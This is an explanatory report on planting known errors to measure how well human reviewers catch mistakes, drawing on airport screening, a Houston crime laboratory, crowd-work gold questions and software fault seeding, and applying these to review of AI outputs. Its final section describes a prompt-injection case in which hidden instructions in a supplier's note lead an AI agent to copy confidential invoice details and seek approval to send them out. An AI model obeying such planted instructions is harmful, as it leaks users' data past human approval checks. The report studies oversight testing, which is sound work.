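Covert tests are too rare to be used to judge individual screeners. The 474 screeners in the European study averaged about 2.5 tests each over four years, compared with hundreds of planted images a year. Covert tests are more useful for checking whether the checkpoint as a whole works and whether screeners with good TIP scores are also better at detecting real weapons.

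### Applying the method to AI outputs

Much of TIP's procedure would work for human review of automated decisions. An organisation could record each response to a planted error under the reviewer's name and reveal the test straight afterwards. It would have to withdraw each planted case before a payment, refusal or command took effect. It could also plant correct decisions to measure false overrides, as airports do with harmless bags.

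Testers in other kinds of human review also have to choose between altering a real case and inventing a whole one. A tester who changes one income figure in a real benefit claim may leave it in conflict with a payslip elsewhere in the file. That conflict could be the error the reviewer should find, or an accidental clue that the claim was altered, like a projected image of a bomb that appears to pass through a shoe. The tester can check every document in an invented claim beforehand, but the test only works if the reviewer cannot contact the claimant, just as a prepared image of a suitcase only works if the screener cannot see the luggage.

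The biggest difference is that a gun in a bag is clearly a threat, whereas people can disagree about whether a benefit decision is wrong. Two experienced assessors may read the same medical report and disagree about whether somebody can work. If one of them approves a planted refusal, that may be a reasonable judgement rather than a miss. Airports have a mild version of this problem. GAO heard that screeners sometimes disagreed about bowling balls and purses with handles shaped like brass knuckles.

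Testers can avoid the problem by planting only errors that nobody would defend, such as a payment based on another person's wages. The results then show whether reviewers catch plain mistakes, but not how well they handle arguable cases, where human judgement may matter most.

Office reviewers also see far fewer cases than screeners. A clerk who checks 30 decisions a day, 3 per cent of them planted, would take about five months to see 100 planted errors. At the same rate of planting, a specialist who checks five long files a day would take about three years, by which time both the specialist and the software might have changed. Many organisations could therefore measure the performance of a team but not of each reviewer in it.

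The link between TIP scores and covert tests also comes from a different task than reviewing AI outputs. The X-ray machines in that study had no automatic detection of explosives, so screeners judged each image themselves. A reviewer of AI outputs starts from the system's answer and may defer to it. The airport results therefore don't establish that reviewers who catch planted AI errors will also catch real ones. To find out, an organisation could have independent experts recheck a sample of decisions that its reviewers had approved, and see whether the reviewers with the best scores on planted errors had let the fewest real errors through.

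## Planted errors in laboratories, crowd work and software

Like airports, some other workplaces plant cases with known answers. A forensic laboratory in Houston plants long cases that several people handle. Researchers who pay people online to label data hide test questions among the real ones, and a worker who fails them may lose pay. Software engineers plant defects in a program to estimate how many real defects their reviewers have missed, a number they can't get from a detection rate alone.

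### Mock cases in a crime laboratory

The Houston Forensic Science Center examines blood, drugs, guns, fingerprints and other evidence, mostly for the city's police. Since 2015 its quality division, which is separate from the sections that do the testing, has slipped mock cases into those sections' ordinary work. *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory* (Hundl, Neuman and colleagues, 2019) describes the process.

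For a mock drink-driving case, quality staff invent a suspect using a website that generates names, pick an address from an online map and create a case number in the police records system. They buy blood with a known alcohol concentration, remove the supplier's label and seal the tubes in the kit that police officers use. The kit then passes through the police property room like any other. Some kinds of evidence also need a request from an officer, so quality staff submit one in the name of a real officer who has agreed to this. They tell the officer about the case so that a call from an analyst doesn't reveal that it is fake.

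By the end of 2018, the division had submitted 973 cases and the analysts had completed 901, of which they recognised 51 as tests. The completed cases include 40 second opinions on gun evidence, in which the examiners knew about the arrangement. Without those, analysts recognised 51 of 861 cases, or about 6 per cent. They recognised 11 per cent of drug cases and 3 per cent of blood and urine cases.

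Small details revealed that the cases were planted. The handwriting on some forms was too neat to be a police officer's, so quality staff began writing with their non-dominant hand. Two analysts who sat near each other received portions of the same drug sample and noticed that their results were almost identical. Another analyst found fingerprints on a crowbar in places where nobody using it would hold it.

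The laboratory gives a gift card to anyone who correctly identifies a mock case and explains what gave it away, and charges one dollar for a wrong guess. This helps the quality division make better mock cases and gives it an estimate of how often the disguise fails. The estimate is a minimum, since an analyst may have suspicions and not report them. The reward also encourages analysts to look for mock cases, as Hundl and colleagues acknowledge.

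### What counted as an error

The laboratory rated all 901 results as satisfactory. Unexpected results came from mistakes staff made when preparing the cases. In one case, they accidentally contaminated a cocaine sample with methamphetamine, and the analyst correctly reported both drugs. Anyone who plants errors should therefore recheck the planted case before blaming the reviewer.

The perfect score also depends on what the laboratory counted. A drug case was satisfactory if the analyst reported the expected substance. On one mock submission form, a ticked box asked for a fingerprint examination of the packaging. A supervisor and then the analyst were supposed to check for the tick, but both missed it, and the drug analysis went ahead without the fingerprint request. This kind of failure matters most in human review, because two people in a row overlooked something in plain view, yet it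 did not reduce the score. The laboratory responded by adding a third check.

Firearms examiners can avoid errors by calling a comparison inconclusive. They compare bullets or cartridge cases under a microscope and conclude that the same gun fired them, that different guns did, or that the marks are inconclusive. Neuman, Hundl and colleagues (2022) report on 51 mock cases in *Blind testing in firearms*. Examiners never matched items from different guns and never ruled out a match between items from the same gun. But when a definite answer existed, 40 per cent of their conclusions were inconclusive, and for items from different guns, 74 per cent were.

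The laboratory accepted these inconclusive answers because the standards of the field allow them when the marks are poor, and because staff had deliberately chosen difficult items. That is reasonable for a badly distorted bullet, but an examiner who called every item inconclusive would never make an error of the kind the laboratory counted. As a safeguard, the section's own manager judged whether each inconclusive answer was sound, but in the early years staff did not consistently record beforehand which items they expected to be inconclusive. The same problem arises when reviewers of automated decisions can pass difficult cases to a colleague, so a tester needs to decide in advance when passing a case on counts as catching the planted error.

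The fingerprint cases are the closest to human review of an automated system. Software searches a database and lists the most similar prints, and an examiner decides whether any of them matches. Gardner, Neuman and Kelley (2021), in *Latent print quality in blind proficiency testing*, studied 376 prints from 144 mock cases. Examiners never named the wrong person, but for 41 per cent of the prints they reported no match even though the true source was in the database, according to CSAFE's *Latent Print Quality in Blind Proficiency Testing* (2025), a summary from the research centre that funded the study.

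The software caused most of those misses. When the true source was in the database, it appeared on the software's list in 41.7 per cent of searches, and examiners overlooked it only twice when it did appear. The laboratory counted a case as satisfactory if the list had left out the right person, which is fair to the examiner. But a police force that wants to know how often the whole process finds a burglar needs a figure that counts those cases as misses. Examiners also did better with clearer prints, reaching the correct conclusion for 68 per cent of the clearest and 31 per cent of the poorest.

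### Tests that analysts know about

Accredited laboratories must already take proficiency tests, but most of these are open, meaning analysts know they are being tested. A supplier sends the samples, and their packaging and paperwork don't look like those of a police case. Gardner, Kelley and Pan (2019), in *Latent Print Proficiency Testing*, surveyed 198 fingerprint examiners after one such test. The prints were high quality, and the examiners found the test relatively easy and may have worked differently than they would on a real case.

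Hundl and colleagues cite a 1977 national study in which laboratories had more misses and more false alarms on disguised samples than on declared ones. The radiologists likewise missed more cancers in their ordinary clinic than in a test session.

An open test can still show whether people have the necessary skill. The one that Gardner and colleagues studied distinguished experienced examiners from inexperienced ones. If reviewers do well on an open test but badly on equally difficult hidden cases, the problem is probably not a lack of ability, and an employer should look at their workload and habits before paying for more training.

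Hidden tests require more effort than money. In 2018 the Houston laboratory spent about $29,000 on supplies for mock blood cases and almost nothing on mock gun cases. Hundl and colleagues suggest that a programme needs at least two full-time staff. According to Houston Forensic Science Center's *Board of Directors Public Meeting Minutes* (2025), the laboratory submitted 4,078 mock cases over ten years and spent roughly 5,000 hours making the evidence, which works out to about an hour and a quarter per case.

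The law review article *Solving Daubert's Dilemma for the Forensic Sciences Through Blind Testing* says that the Houston laboratory ran blind tests without a substantial increase in its budget, but that smaller laboratories with no quality division would find this hard to do. Even Houston now does less blind testing. Its targets totaled 71 cases a month in 2018 and 28 in spring 2026, according to Houston Forensic Science Center's *Board of Directors Meeting* (2026).

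### Hidden questions in paid online work

Researchers and companies often pay people online to label images, judge sentences or rate videos. They mix in questions whose answers they already know, usually called gold questions, to find out who is answering carefully.

*Swift Linked Data Miner* (2017) describes a typical arrangement, in which workers judged whether computer-generated statements were true. Workers first took a quiz of only gold questions, and those who passed could start paid work. Each set of paid questions contained one gold question. Workers who got it wrong received nothing for that set, and the researchers discarded their other answers in it. Some gold questions had the answer "yes" and others "no", so that nobody could pass by always giving the same answer.

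The quiz at the start matters because a single yes-or-no question is a weak test. A worker who guessed at random would pass half of the sets, get paid for them and fill the data with guesses, but would have only about a one in a thousand chance of getting ten quiz questions right. A careful worker who is right 95 per cent of the time would pass most quizzes but lose the pay for about one set in 20 by mistake.

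Advice on the number of gold questions varies. *Swift Linked Data Miner* cites a recommendation that they make up 10 to 20 per cent of the total. *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* (2021) gives a rule of thumb from earlier research that the number should be the square root of the number of labels a worker provides, so a worker who labels 400 images would get 20 gold questions. *Quality Control in Crowdsourcing* (2018), a survey of the field, cites a finding that workers are most precise when the gold questions are divided evenly among the possible answers.

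### How workers find the hidden questions

Good gold questions take time to write, so researchers are tempted to reuse a small number of them. *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing* describes how workers then notice the repeats and flag the questions as tests.

Workers who compare notes can identify the test ("gold") questions even if no worker sees the same question twice. Suppose a job has 10,000 ordinary questions and 50 gold ones, and each worker gets a random selection of 180 ordinary and 20 gold. On average, two workers will share about three ordinary questions and eight gold ones. A question they share is therefore a test about 70 per cent of the time, so they can answer the shared questions carefully and guess the rest. If there were 1,000 gold questions to draw from, two workers would share fewer than one gold question on average, and a shared question would be about as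 likely as any other to be a test.

Workers may also find the answer without doing the task. *Ensuring Reliable Participation in Subjective Video Quality Tests Across Platforms* (2025) describes studies in which people rated the quality of compressed videos. The researchers invited 26 workers whose earlier behaviour had looked suspicious to a diagnostic test. The results pointed to systematic behaviour, and the researchers advised others to make sure that a video's metadata (the technical details stored with it) does not correspond to the expected answer.

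They then wrote new gold questions and used them in a new test to reject 38.8 per cent of submissions. As a check, they included a second set of hidden questions that played no part in deciding whom to reject. The remaining participants passed those 97.5 per cent of the time.

The choice of gold questions changed the study's findings. In theory, viewers should see no difference between an original video and a lightly compressed copy, which would give a score of about zero. The score was −1.6 with no gold questions, −1.9 with the old ones and −0.1 with the new ones. The old questions did not correct the result and may have made it worse, possibly because workers who relied on metadata passed them and then rated the other videos the same way. If people can use a shortcut to pass a hidden test, the test may favour those who use that shortcut.

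*Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) sets two conditions for a good gold question. Its answer should be certain, because otherwise a thoughtful worker may look like one who guesses, and it should resemble the other questions in format and content. These conditions conflict when many of the other questions are ambiguous, because questions whose answers are certain will then be easier than average.

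### Estimating the errors that nobody found

The computer scientist Harlan Mills developed error seeding at IBM to estimate how many faults remained in a program, according to *Software Quality*. The article explains that the number of faults already found is a poor guide, because finding many early usually means that many more remain.

Cameron (2013), in *Fault Seeding and Mutation Adequacy*, sets out the procedure. Somebody adds defects to a program without telling the people who test it, and later counts how many of these the testers found. Let S be the number of planted defects and s the number that the testers find. Let n be the number of real defects they find along the way, and N the unknown total of real defects. If testers find the same share of both kinds, then:

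s/S = n/N, so N = n·S/s

Suppose an engineer plants 20 defects, and reviewers find 15 of them along with 30 real ones. They have found three-quarters of the planted defects, so the 30 real ones should also be three-quarters of all the real defects. The estimate is therefore 30 × 20 / 15 = 40 real defects, which leaves 10 still to be found.

The calculation would also work for benefit decisions, but n must include only overrides that someone has confirmed as correct. If 10 of the 30 "real errors" were correct decisions that the reviewers had overridden by mistake, the estimate would fall from 40 errors to about 27.

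Small numbers also make the estimate imprecise. Reviewers who find three-quarters of planted defects on average could easily find 13 or 17 out of 20 by chance. If they also found 30 real defects, the estimated number still hidden would be about 16 in the first case and about 5 in the second.

### When planted defects are easier to find

The main weakness is the assumption that planted and real defects are equally hard to find, which a larger sample would not fix. In each row of the table, reviewers find 15 of 20 planted defects and 30 real ones, so Mills's formula always gives an estimate of 40 real defects, with 10 still hidden. The rows differ in the share of real defects that reviewers actually find.

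| Share of planted defects found | Share of real defects found | True number of real defects | Real defects still hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 75% | 40 | 10 |
| 75% | 50% | 60 | 30 |
| 75% | 30% | 100 | **70** |

In the last row, a manager who trusted the formula would release a program with seven times as many hidden defects as expected. The estimate equals the true number of defects multiplied by the ratio of the detection rate for real defects to the rate for planted ones. Here that ratio is 30/75, or 0.4, so the formula gives an estimate of 40 defects when there are 100. If planted defects were harder to find than real ones, the estimate would be too high.

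Planted defects are likely to be easier to find than real ones. An engineer can quickly change a plus sign to a minus or delete a line, but real defects often come from a misunderstanding of what the program should do, or from two parts that work separately but fail when combined. The problem gets worse as testing continues, because testers find the easy defects first, and the real ones that remain are increasingly unlike the ones an engineer would think to plant.

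One way around this, without inventing any defects, is to have two people review the same program independently and treat the defects the first person finds as the planted ones. If the first finds 20 real defects, the second finds 30, and 15 appear on both lists, the formula again gives a total of 40. But a defect that is hard for one reviewer to find is usually hard for the other too, so this method also tends to underestimate the total.

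### Who plants the case and whom it could harm

The three practices differ in who controls the test and what happens if it goes wrong.

| | Who plants the case | Who knows the answer | Possible harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Crime laboratory** | Quality division, with section managers for gun evidence | Quality staff and some managers | False entries in police databases, delays to real cases |
| **Crowd work** | The researcher or company that pays | The same researcher or company | A careful worker loses pay over a bad question |
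| **Software** | An engineer who is not reviewing the program | That engineer | A planted defect stays in the released program |

Houston's arrangement is the most independent. It is less so for guns, where the managers who create the evidence also run the section being tested. In crowd work, the people who write the questions also decide whether to pay, so a worker who believes the official answer is wrong has to argue with people who save money by refusing to pay.

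The Houston laboratory tries to keep mock evidence out of national databases. Its DNA analysts compare unknown profiles with an internal list that includes staff and purchased samples, which stops a mock profile from entering the national database. As a result, a mock DNA case can show whether analysts read a profile correctly, but not what happens when they search the national database. Volunteers' fingerprints are in the local database under false names, and mock fingerprint cases involve only property and other nonviolent crimes because examiners search for prints from those crimes only locally.

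Mock cases also take time that analysts could spend on real ones. The Houston Forensic Science Center told its board in January 2026 that drug tests on blood and urine had taken about 280 days on average in 2025. Each mock case may have made somebody's wait slightly longer.

In software, the engineer must keep a list of the planted defects and remove every one before release, including those the reviewers missed. Planting them in a copy of the program is safer, because the engineer can delete the copy afterwards. But the reviewers must believe the copy is the version customers will receive, or they will know they are being tested.

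## Designing a seeded-error test and reading its result

Suppose an office uses software to propose decisions on benefit claims. Its reviewers handle 200 proposals a day and override 1 per cent of them. The office can plant errors among the proposals to estimate how many wrong decisions the reviewers let through, but the estimate will mean very little if the errors are badly chosen.

### Choosing the errors

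The best source of planted errors is the office's own history. A tester can take a mistake exposed by an appeal, complaint or audit and reuse it in the file of an invented claimant with different documents. Made-up errors tend to be too easy to spot. For *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers to test AI tools that review research. The tools found the first set so readily that Litvak had to write harder ones, partly by deleting information. Seven of the final 100 errors were missed by every tool, and all seven were deletions. Human reviewers may have different weaknesses, but benefit decisions also go wrong because a document is missing, so the test should include omissions.

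Appeals mostly reveal wrongful refusals, so testers should also add errors that turn up when staff recheck a random sample of old decisions.

Tests with realistic errors may produce embarrassingly low scores. EPRI, a research institute for the electricity industry, reports that the pass rate for experienced, certified inspectors is rarely above 50 per cent on their first attempt at a test that simulates field inspections. Some of these tests use flawed parts taken out of service, so they can't be dismissed as artificial.

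Experts must then agree that each planted decision is wrong. Two of them should decide each case separately, without knowing what answer the tester intends, and the tester should drop any case on which they differ. In *EduPanel*, Dong, Lin and Lee (2026) asked 12 people with teaching experience to check an AI system's scores for educational videos, after altering 34 of the scores by at least two points on a five-point scale. They discarded eight of the 34 because the experts had no clear consensus or because spotting the error required knowledge from outside the video. Keeping those eight would have counted some reasonable judgements as misses.

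The experts caught 44 per cent of the remaining errors and wrongly objected to 10 per cent of the correct scores. They caught 29 per cent of the two-point errors and 55 per cent of the four-point errors, so a tester could nearly double the catch rate by planting larger errors. An office should publish the types and sizes of its planted errors along with its test results.

The test also has to define what counts as a catch. Dong and colleagues counted an error as caught if the expert rated their agreement with the AI's score at 1 or 2 out of 5, even though the expert didn't have to change the score. In a benefits office, a reviewer who has doubts about a payment but approves it has not stopped the error, so only an override, or a referral to a colleague who then overrides, should count.

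Each planted error needs a matching control, a correct case of the same type and length. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) points out that scoring only the errors people catch rewards suspicion, and recommends including statements that are surprising but true. If a planted error attributes somebody else's wages to a claimant, the control might be a claimant who really had two employers and a sudden pay rise.

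### Hiding the cases and stopping them in time

The tester mixes errors and controls into the ordinary queue at random times. Case numbers, dates and the record of who has handled each file must look normal. At the Houston crime laboratory, analysts recognised some mock blood kits because several with consecutive case numbers arrived in the same batch. Hundl and colleagues report that a fingerprint examiner recognised another mock case because the evidence record showed that the quality division had handled it.

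Every planted case also needs a block that stops it after the reviewer's decision but before any payment, letter or entry in another agency's records. A small group outside the review team keeps the list of planted cases, and the payment software stops any decision on a listed case. The office should first test the block on a harmless control, and should not plant any case it cannot reliably block. It should then compare the list with the day's payments every evening.

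Reviewers should have their usual time, files and phone lines, because the score measures their working conditions as well as their skill. In *Counting the Bandages* (2026), an AI reviewer looked for planted errors in drafts, with a limited number of look-ups in company accounts. It caught none without a look-up, 32 per cent with one, 48 per cent with three and 100 per cent with nine. A person who has no time to open a payslip cannot notice that it contradicts the claim either, although the experiment is not evidence about how people behave.

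If the main purpose is measurement, the office should wait until the end of the test to tell reviewers which cases it planted. Immediate feedback is good training, but it could change their performance during the test.

### Setting the pass mark

Before the test starts, the office should write down how many errors it will plant, what detection rate and false override rate it requires, and what it will do if the reviewers fall short. If it waits until the results are in, it can always find a standard that they have met.

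The simplest standard is an unbroken run of catches. If reviewers catch each planted error with probability p, their chance of catching n in a row is p multiplied by itself n times. The usual approach is to find the value of p at which such a run would happen only 5 per cent of the time. This is the one-sided 95 per cent lower bound on the detection rate:

p = 0.05^(1/n)

The lower bound on the detection rate is only 74 per cent after 10 catches in a row, rising to 90 per cent after 29 and 95 per cent after 59.

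As a quick approximation, the true miss rate is at most about 3/n. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, an article for surgeons, credits this "rule of three" to the statistician Hanley and warns against assuming that a technique is safe because nothing has gone wrong so far.

NASA requires people who look for cracks in critical spacecraft parts to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that they can find 90 per cent of flaws. *Guidebook for Limited Sample Probability of Detection (LS-POD) Demonstration* (Koshti, Parker and colleagues, 2021) describes one accepted test, which requires at least 29 specimens with flaws of a chosen size. The result applies only to flaws of that size, so an office would need a separate test for each type of error. NASA's tests also include specimens without flaws, to measure false alarms.

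Requiring a perfect run is harsh, because a team that really catches 95 per cent of errors has only a 23 per cent chance of catching 29 in a row. Allowing some misses makes the test fairer but longer. Each row of the table gives a test that, if passed, supports a detection rate of at least 90 per cent. The table assumes an office that plants one error per 100 cases and so gets two results a day.

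| Planted errors | Misses allowed | Working days | Chance that a team with a true rate of 95% passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 | 0 | 15 | 23% |
| 46 | 1 | 23 | 32% |
| 61 | 2 | 31 | 41% |
| 103 | 5 | 52 | 59% |

Repeating a failed test until the team passes would defeat the purpose. A team that catches exactly 90 per cent of errors has about a 5 per cent chance of catching all 29 in one test, but a 38 per cent chance of doing so at least once in ten tests.

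At this rate, planting 100 errors takes 50 working days. The Houston laboratory aimed for mock cases to make up 5 per cent of its work, a rate that would cut the time to ten days. But errors would then be much more common than usual, which could inflate the score.

Most results will include misses. Suppose the reviewers catch 60 of the 100 errors. The standard exact method, the Clopper–Pearson interval, gives a lower limit of 49.7 per cent, the detection rate at which reviewers would catch 60 or more errors 2.5 per cent of the time. The upper limit is 69.7 per cent, the rate at which they would catch 60 or fewer 2.5 per cent of the time. The office can say that its reviewers catch between about half and 70 per cent of errors like these, and it can rule out a rate of 90 per cent.

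The pass mark should also specify whether the bound is one-sided or two-sided. GraphPad, which makes statistical software, explains that when there are no failures, its program's 95 per cent interval gives 97.5 per cent confidence. For 29 catches out of 29, this lowers the bound from 90 per cent to 88, so the same team could pass or fail depending on the software.

A low false override rate is much harder to establish with planted cases. By the same formula, the office would need 299 controls with no overrides to show a rate below 1 per cent, and 2,995 to show a rate below 0.1 per cent. Rechecking real overrides is easier. If experts examine the 100 overrides from 10,000 ordinary cases and find that ten were mistakes, the false override rate is about 0.1 per cent. Planted controls still help identify reviewers who reject anything that looks odd.

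### One reviewer or the whole process

Fifty days of testing can be enough to judge the office but not each person in it. If five reviewers share the work equally, each sees 20 planted errors. A reviewer who catches 12 of them could have a true detection rate anywhere from 36 to 81 per cent. Even if all five had the same true rate of 60 per cent, the highest scorer would typically catch 14 or 15 and the lowest 9 or 10, purely by chance. For each reviewer to see 100 planted errors, the test would have to run 250 working days, or about a year.

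An office average can also hide a weak reviewer. A team that catches 90 per cent of errors might have four people who catch everything and a fifth who catches half. The office therefore needs to decide before the test whether it wants to know how many errors get through or who is missing them, because finding out who is missing them takes far more data.

For several common inspection methods, NASA avoids testing every inspector, which it describes as resource intensive. Instead, it publishes standard flaw sizes large enough for any qualified inspector to find reliably. Prosser (2023), a NASA specialist in these methods, says the aim was to choose sizes at which 95 per cent of inspectors would meet the agency's standard. The sizes come partly from a study for the Space Shuttle in the early 1970s, which tested inspectors from several companies on a large number of flaws. For other methods and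 smaller flaws, inspectors must take individual tests and repeat them periodically. A benefits office could similarly find out which errors nearly all its trained reviewers catch, rely on human review for those, and look for other safeguards against the rest.

Some cases never reach a reviewer. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) discusses AI developers where automated monitors pass only a tiny share of AI activity to people. It proposes planting flaws across all of that activity and counting how many get past both the monitors and the people. Similarly, if a benefits office's software pays 80 per cent of claims automatically and reviewers catch 60 per cent of the errors in the rest, the whole process may catch only 12 per cent of errors. To measure this, testers must plant errors among all claims, not only those in the reviewers' queue.

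### Estimating how many errors get through

In the example, the override rate R is 1 per cent, the false override rate f is 0.1 per cent and the detection rate h is 60 per cent. The earlier formula for the override rate, R = e·h + (1 − e)·f, now has only one unknown, the system error rate e. Multiplying out the brackets gives R = f + e·(h − f), and rearranging gives:

e = (R − f) / (h − f)

Epidemiologists call this the Rogan–Gladen estimator and use it to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test. Rogan and Gladen's *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (1978) showed that the share of people who test positive is a bad estimate of the share who are ill. The override rate is a bad estimate of the error rate for the same reason.

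With the office's figures, e is 0.009 divided by 0.599, or about 1.5 per cent. In 10,000 cases, the software makes about 150 mistakes, of which the reviewers catch 90 and miss 60. Mills's method for software defects gives the same answer, since 90 × 100/60 is 150. The office must leave planted cases out of the override rate, or their errors will be counted as the software's own.

The estimate of 60 errors passed per 10,000 could be anywhere from 39 to 91 if the detection rate could be anywhere from 49.7 to 69.7 per cent, even if the other two figures are exact. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) allows for all the uncertainties together. It recalculates a corrected rate 10,000 times, each time varying the two accuracy figures and drawing a new sample from the 82 papers in its data. It resamples whole papers because results from the same paper may be alike. An office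 could resample whole reviewers, since one person's misses may have a common cause.

### When the estimate fails

The formula divides by h − f, which is zero if the two rates are equal. Edwards, Zivich and colleagues point out in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* that the observed rate would then be the same whatever the true rate was, so it contains no information about the true rate. This happens when a reviewer overrides 1 per cent of cases at random, because h and f are then both 1 per cent.

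Small measurement errors have large effects when h is close to f. If R is 1 per cent, h is 2 per cent and f is 0.9 per cent, the formula gives an error rate of 9.1 per cent. If f is really 0.95 per cent, the answer drops to 4.8 per cent, but an office could hardly measure a difference that small. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, explains that the variance of the estimate grows with the inverse square of h − f, so halving h − f roughly quadruples the variance.

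When errors are rare, uncertainty about f can make the estimate unreliable even if h is high. Edwards and colleagues apply the formula to rapid HIV tests from 225 pregnant people in East Africa. Twelve tested positive, or 5.3 per cent, which the correction reduces to 2.4 per cent. But the false alarm rate came from only 32 people without HIV, one of whom had tested positive. The corrected estimate has a standard error of 3.7 percentage points, so the true figure could plausibly be between zero and nearly 10 per cent. *Counting the Uncounted* (2026), a study of police crash reports, warns that if only about one case in a thousand is real, the corrected count is meaningless unless the false alarm rate is almost zero.

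The formula can also give a negative error rate, which is impossible. This would have happened if the office had put its false override rate at 2 per cent. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* replaces negative estimates with zero, but an office that reported zero would seem to have perfect software. A negative result is better treated as a sign that one of the inputs is wrong or too imprecise.

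*Catching One in Five* (2026) describes an AI checker that flagged no problems in one batch of conversations and caught only about a fifth of the problems elsewhere. No correction could recover the true error rate from the batch with no flags. Likewise, an office whose reviewers override nothing cannot work out its true error rate from its override rate.

The most serious difficulty is that reviewers may catch planted errors more often than real ones. Ghanem proposes a ratio to measure this. It divides the share of the system's own errors that a checker misses by the share of independently planted errors that it misses. A ratio of 1 means the planted errors were a fair test. If the office's reviewers miss 40 per cent of planted errors but 70 per cent of real ones, the ratio is 1.75. Because the software is wrong 3 per cent of the time, about 210 errors per 10,000 then get through instead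 of 60.

A ratio above 1 is quite likely, because a reviewer who reads the software's answer before forming a view may find its mistakes convincing, and a planted mistake may lack the plausible reasoning that makes them so. The ratio may also change when the software is updated. Fiedler had an AI judge mark biology answers from two language models, and the equivalent of h − f was 0.09 for one model's answers and 0.38 for the other's. An office should therefore repeat its test after a major update.

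### Blind re-review as a check

To find out whether planted errors resemble real ones, the office needs to examine real cases. In blind re-review, it draws a random sample of finished cases, and a second person decides each one from the original documents without seeing the software's proposal or the first reviewer's decision.

If the reviewers catch 60 per cent of errors, a random sample of 500 approved cases should contain about three wrong decisions. If they catch only 30 per cent, it should contain about eleven. A sample of this size is therefore large enough to show that the planted errors were much too easy, but it gives only a rough estimate of the error rate. Three wrong decisions in 500 cases are compatible with a true error rate anywhere from 0.1 to 1.7 per cent.

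The main burden is time. If deciding a case from scratch takes 20 minutes, 500 cases take about 167 hours, or a little over four weeks of full-time work for one person. Planting errors takes time too. If each planted error took as long to make as a mock case in Houston, about an hour and a quarter, 100 of them would take 125 hours.

The second reviewer will also make mistakes. If they wrongly disagree with 2 per cent of correct decisions, the sample will produce about ten false disagreements, compared with three real errors. A third person should settle each disagreement without knowing whose answer is whose. In Houston, a second firearms examiner normally sees the first examiner's notes, but in 40 cases the laboratory hid them. The two examiners reached different conclusions in eight of the 40, and settled all eight by discussion. This suggests that ordinary second opinions, given with the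 first answer in view, may conceal some disagreement, but it doesn't mean that the error rate was one in five.

Two people can agree and both be wrong. In Dong and colleagues' study, all 12 experts, working without the AI's comments, accepted a biology video that placed DNA copying at the wrong stage of cell division. The AI system had detected the mistake. An office can reduce this risk by showing second reviewers the software's proposal after they have recorded their own decisions, and asking them to explain any difference.

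Re-reviewed cases can also provide a better estimate of the error rate. Fiedler examined a method that takes the error rate in a sample of real cases that people have checked and adjusts it if the sample contains unusually many or few flagged cases. In his simulations, this method performed much better than the Rogan–Gladen estimator when the checker was poor. For this estimate, the sample must include overridden cases as well as approved ones.

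### Objections to planting errors

Reviewers who know about the test may start hunting for planted cases. That helps the office if they check every file properly, but they may instead look for signs of a fake, as airport screeners can when the software places a threat image badly. Controls help if testers make them the same way as the errors, because recognising a fake then doesn't reveal whether its decision is wrong. The office can also ask reviewers which cases they suspected and recalculate the detection rate without those. Ghanem adds that testers should keep the collection of errors secret and replace its contents regularly.

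Scores will probably still be somewhat inflated. Pistillo and colleagues expect seeded-error tests to overstate how well reviewers detect real flaws, because people behave differently when they suspect a test. A low score is therefore stronger evidence than a high one. Reviewers who miss 40 per cent of planted errors while watching for them are unlikely to do better when they aren't thinking about a test.

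A manager who wants a good score can plant easy errors, so someone who does not answer for the reviewers' performance should choose the errors, preferably by drawing at random from a list of confirmed past mistakes. Reviewers from another office could try the same cases first to show how hard they are. If the planted errors were still too easy, blind re-review will also reveal this by uncovering more real errors than the test predicted.

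Planted errors may make staff feel that their employer is trying to trick them, and they will have a point if they learn about the test only after failing it. The office can tell everyone in advance that it plants errors, roughly how often, and who will see the results. It needs to keep secret only which cases contain them. Hundl and colleagues consider the support of both managers and analysts essential, and recommend introducing such a programme gradually. They add that analysts benefit because they can cite the results when they testify in court. Reviewers of automated decisions might likewise welcome evidence that they do their jobs well. Even so, some people will work less happily knowing that any file might be a test.

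Planted cases could harm real people if a false refusal reached a claimant or a false debt entered a credit file. The block on each case is the main protection, and testers should never use a real person's identity. Some work does not allow these safeguards, because a reviewer may telephone the claimant before deciding or a decision may take effect immediately. For such work, the office should run the test on a separate copy of its system and accept that reviewers will know about it and may try harder than usual. Planted cases also delay real ones, though one error and one control per 100 real cases add only about 2 per cent to reviewers' work. The office itself estimates that about 60 of the 10,000 real cases in the 50-day test end in a wrong decision that nobody catches, so a small delay seems reasonable to learn how often reviewers miss errors.

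Managers might also use low scores to blame staff who never had enough time to check. This would be unfair and would undermine the test, because reviewers who fear punishment for every miss can simply override more cases. The office should publish the number of cases per reviewer per hour alongside the detection rate. It can also test whether workload is the problem by giving a randomly chosen half of the reviewers fewer cases for several weeks. If their detection rate is much higher than their colleagues', the workload caused the low scores, and the people who set it should be held responsible.

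What managers tell reviewers about the software may also matter. In *Counting the Bandages*, the AI reviewer made about seven fewer look-ups when it was told 3 per cent of drafts were wrong, although the true figure was 30 per cent. If people respond similarly, a manager who keeps praising the software's accuracy is partly responsible for the errors reviewers miss. Individual scores based on 20 planted errors are also too imprecise to justify discipline. Until the office has results from far more planted errors, it should use the scores only to offer training.

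## Testing the people who approve AI agents' actions

A benefits reviewer usually judges one finished decision at a time, but someone who supervises an AI agent may have to approve dozens of small steps before there is a result to judge. At each approval checkpoint, the agent proposes an action, such as running a command, paying a bill, sending a message or changing code, and waits for a person to allow or refuse it. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*, Claude Code asked for approval before every file write and shell command (an instruction to the computer's operating system) until Anthropic began changing the default in August 2026.

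### Harmless requests in a harmful sequence

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to check supplier invoices and send an outside auditor only the totals. A supplier's note contains hidden instructions, and the agent follows them by copying the full invoice details into a file called report.csv. It then asks for permission to send the file to the auditor. The user has already approved the auditor as a recipient and the file name is ordinary, so nothing in the request looks wrong. The reviewer can catch the error only by connecting the request to the original instruction and to what the agent did several steps earlier.

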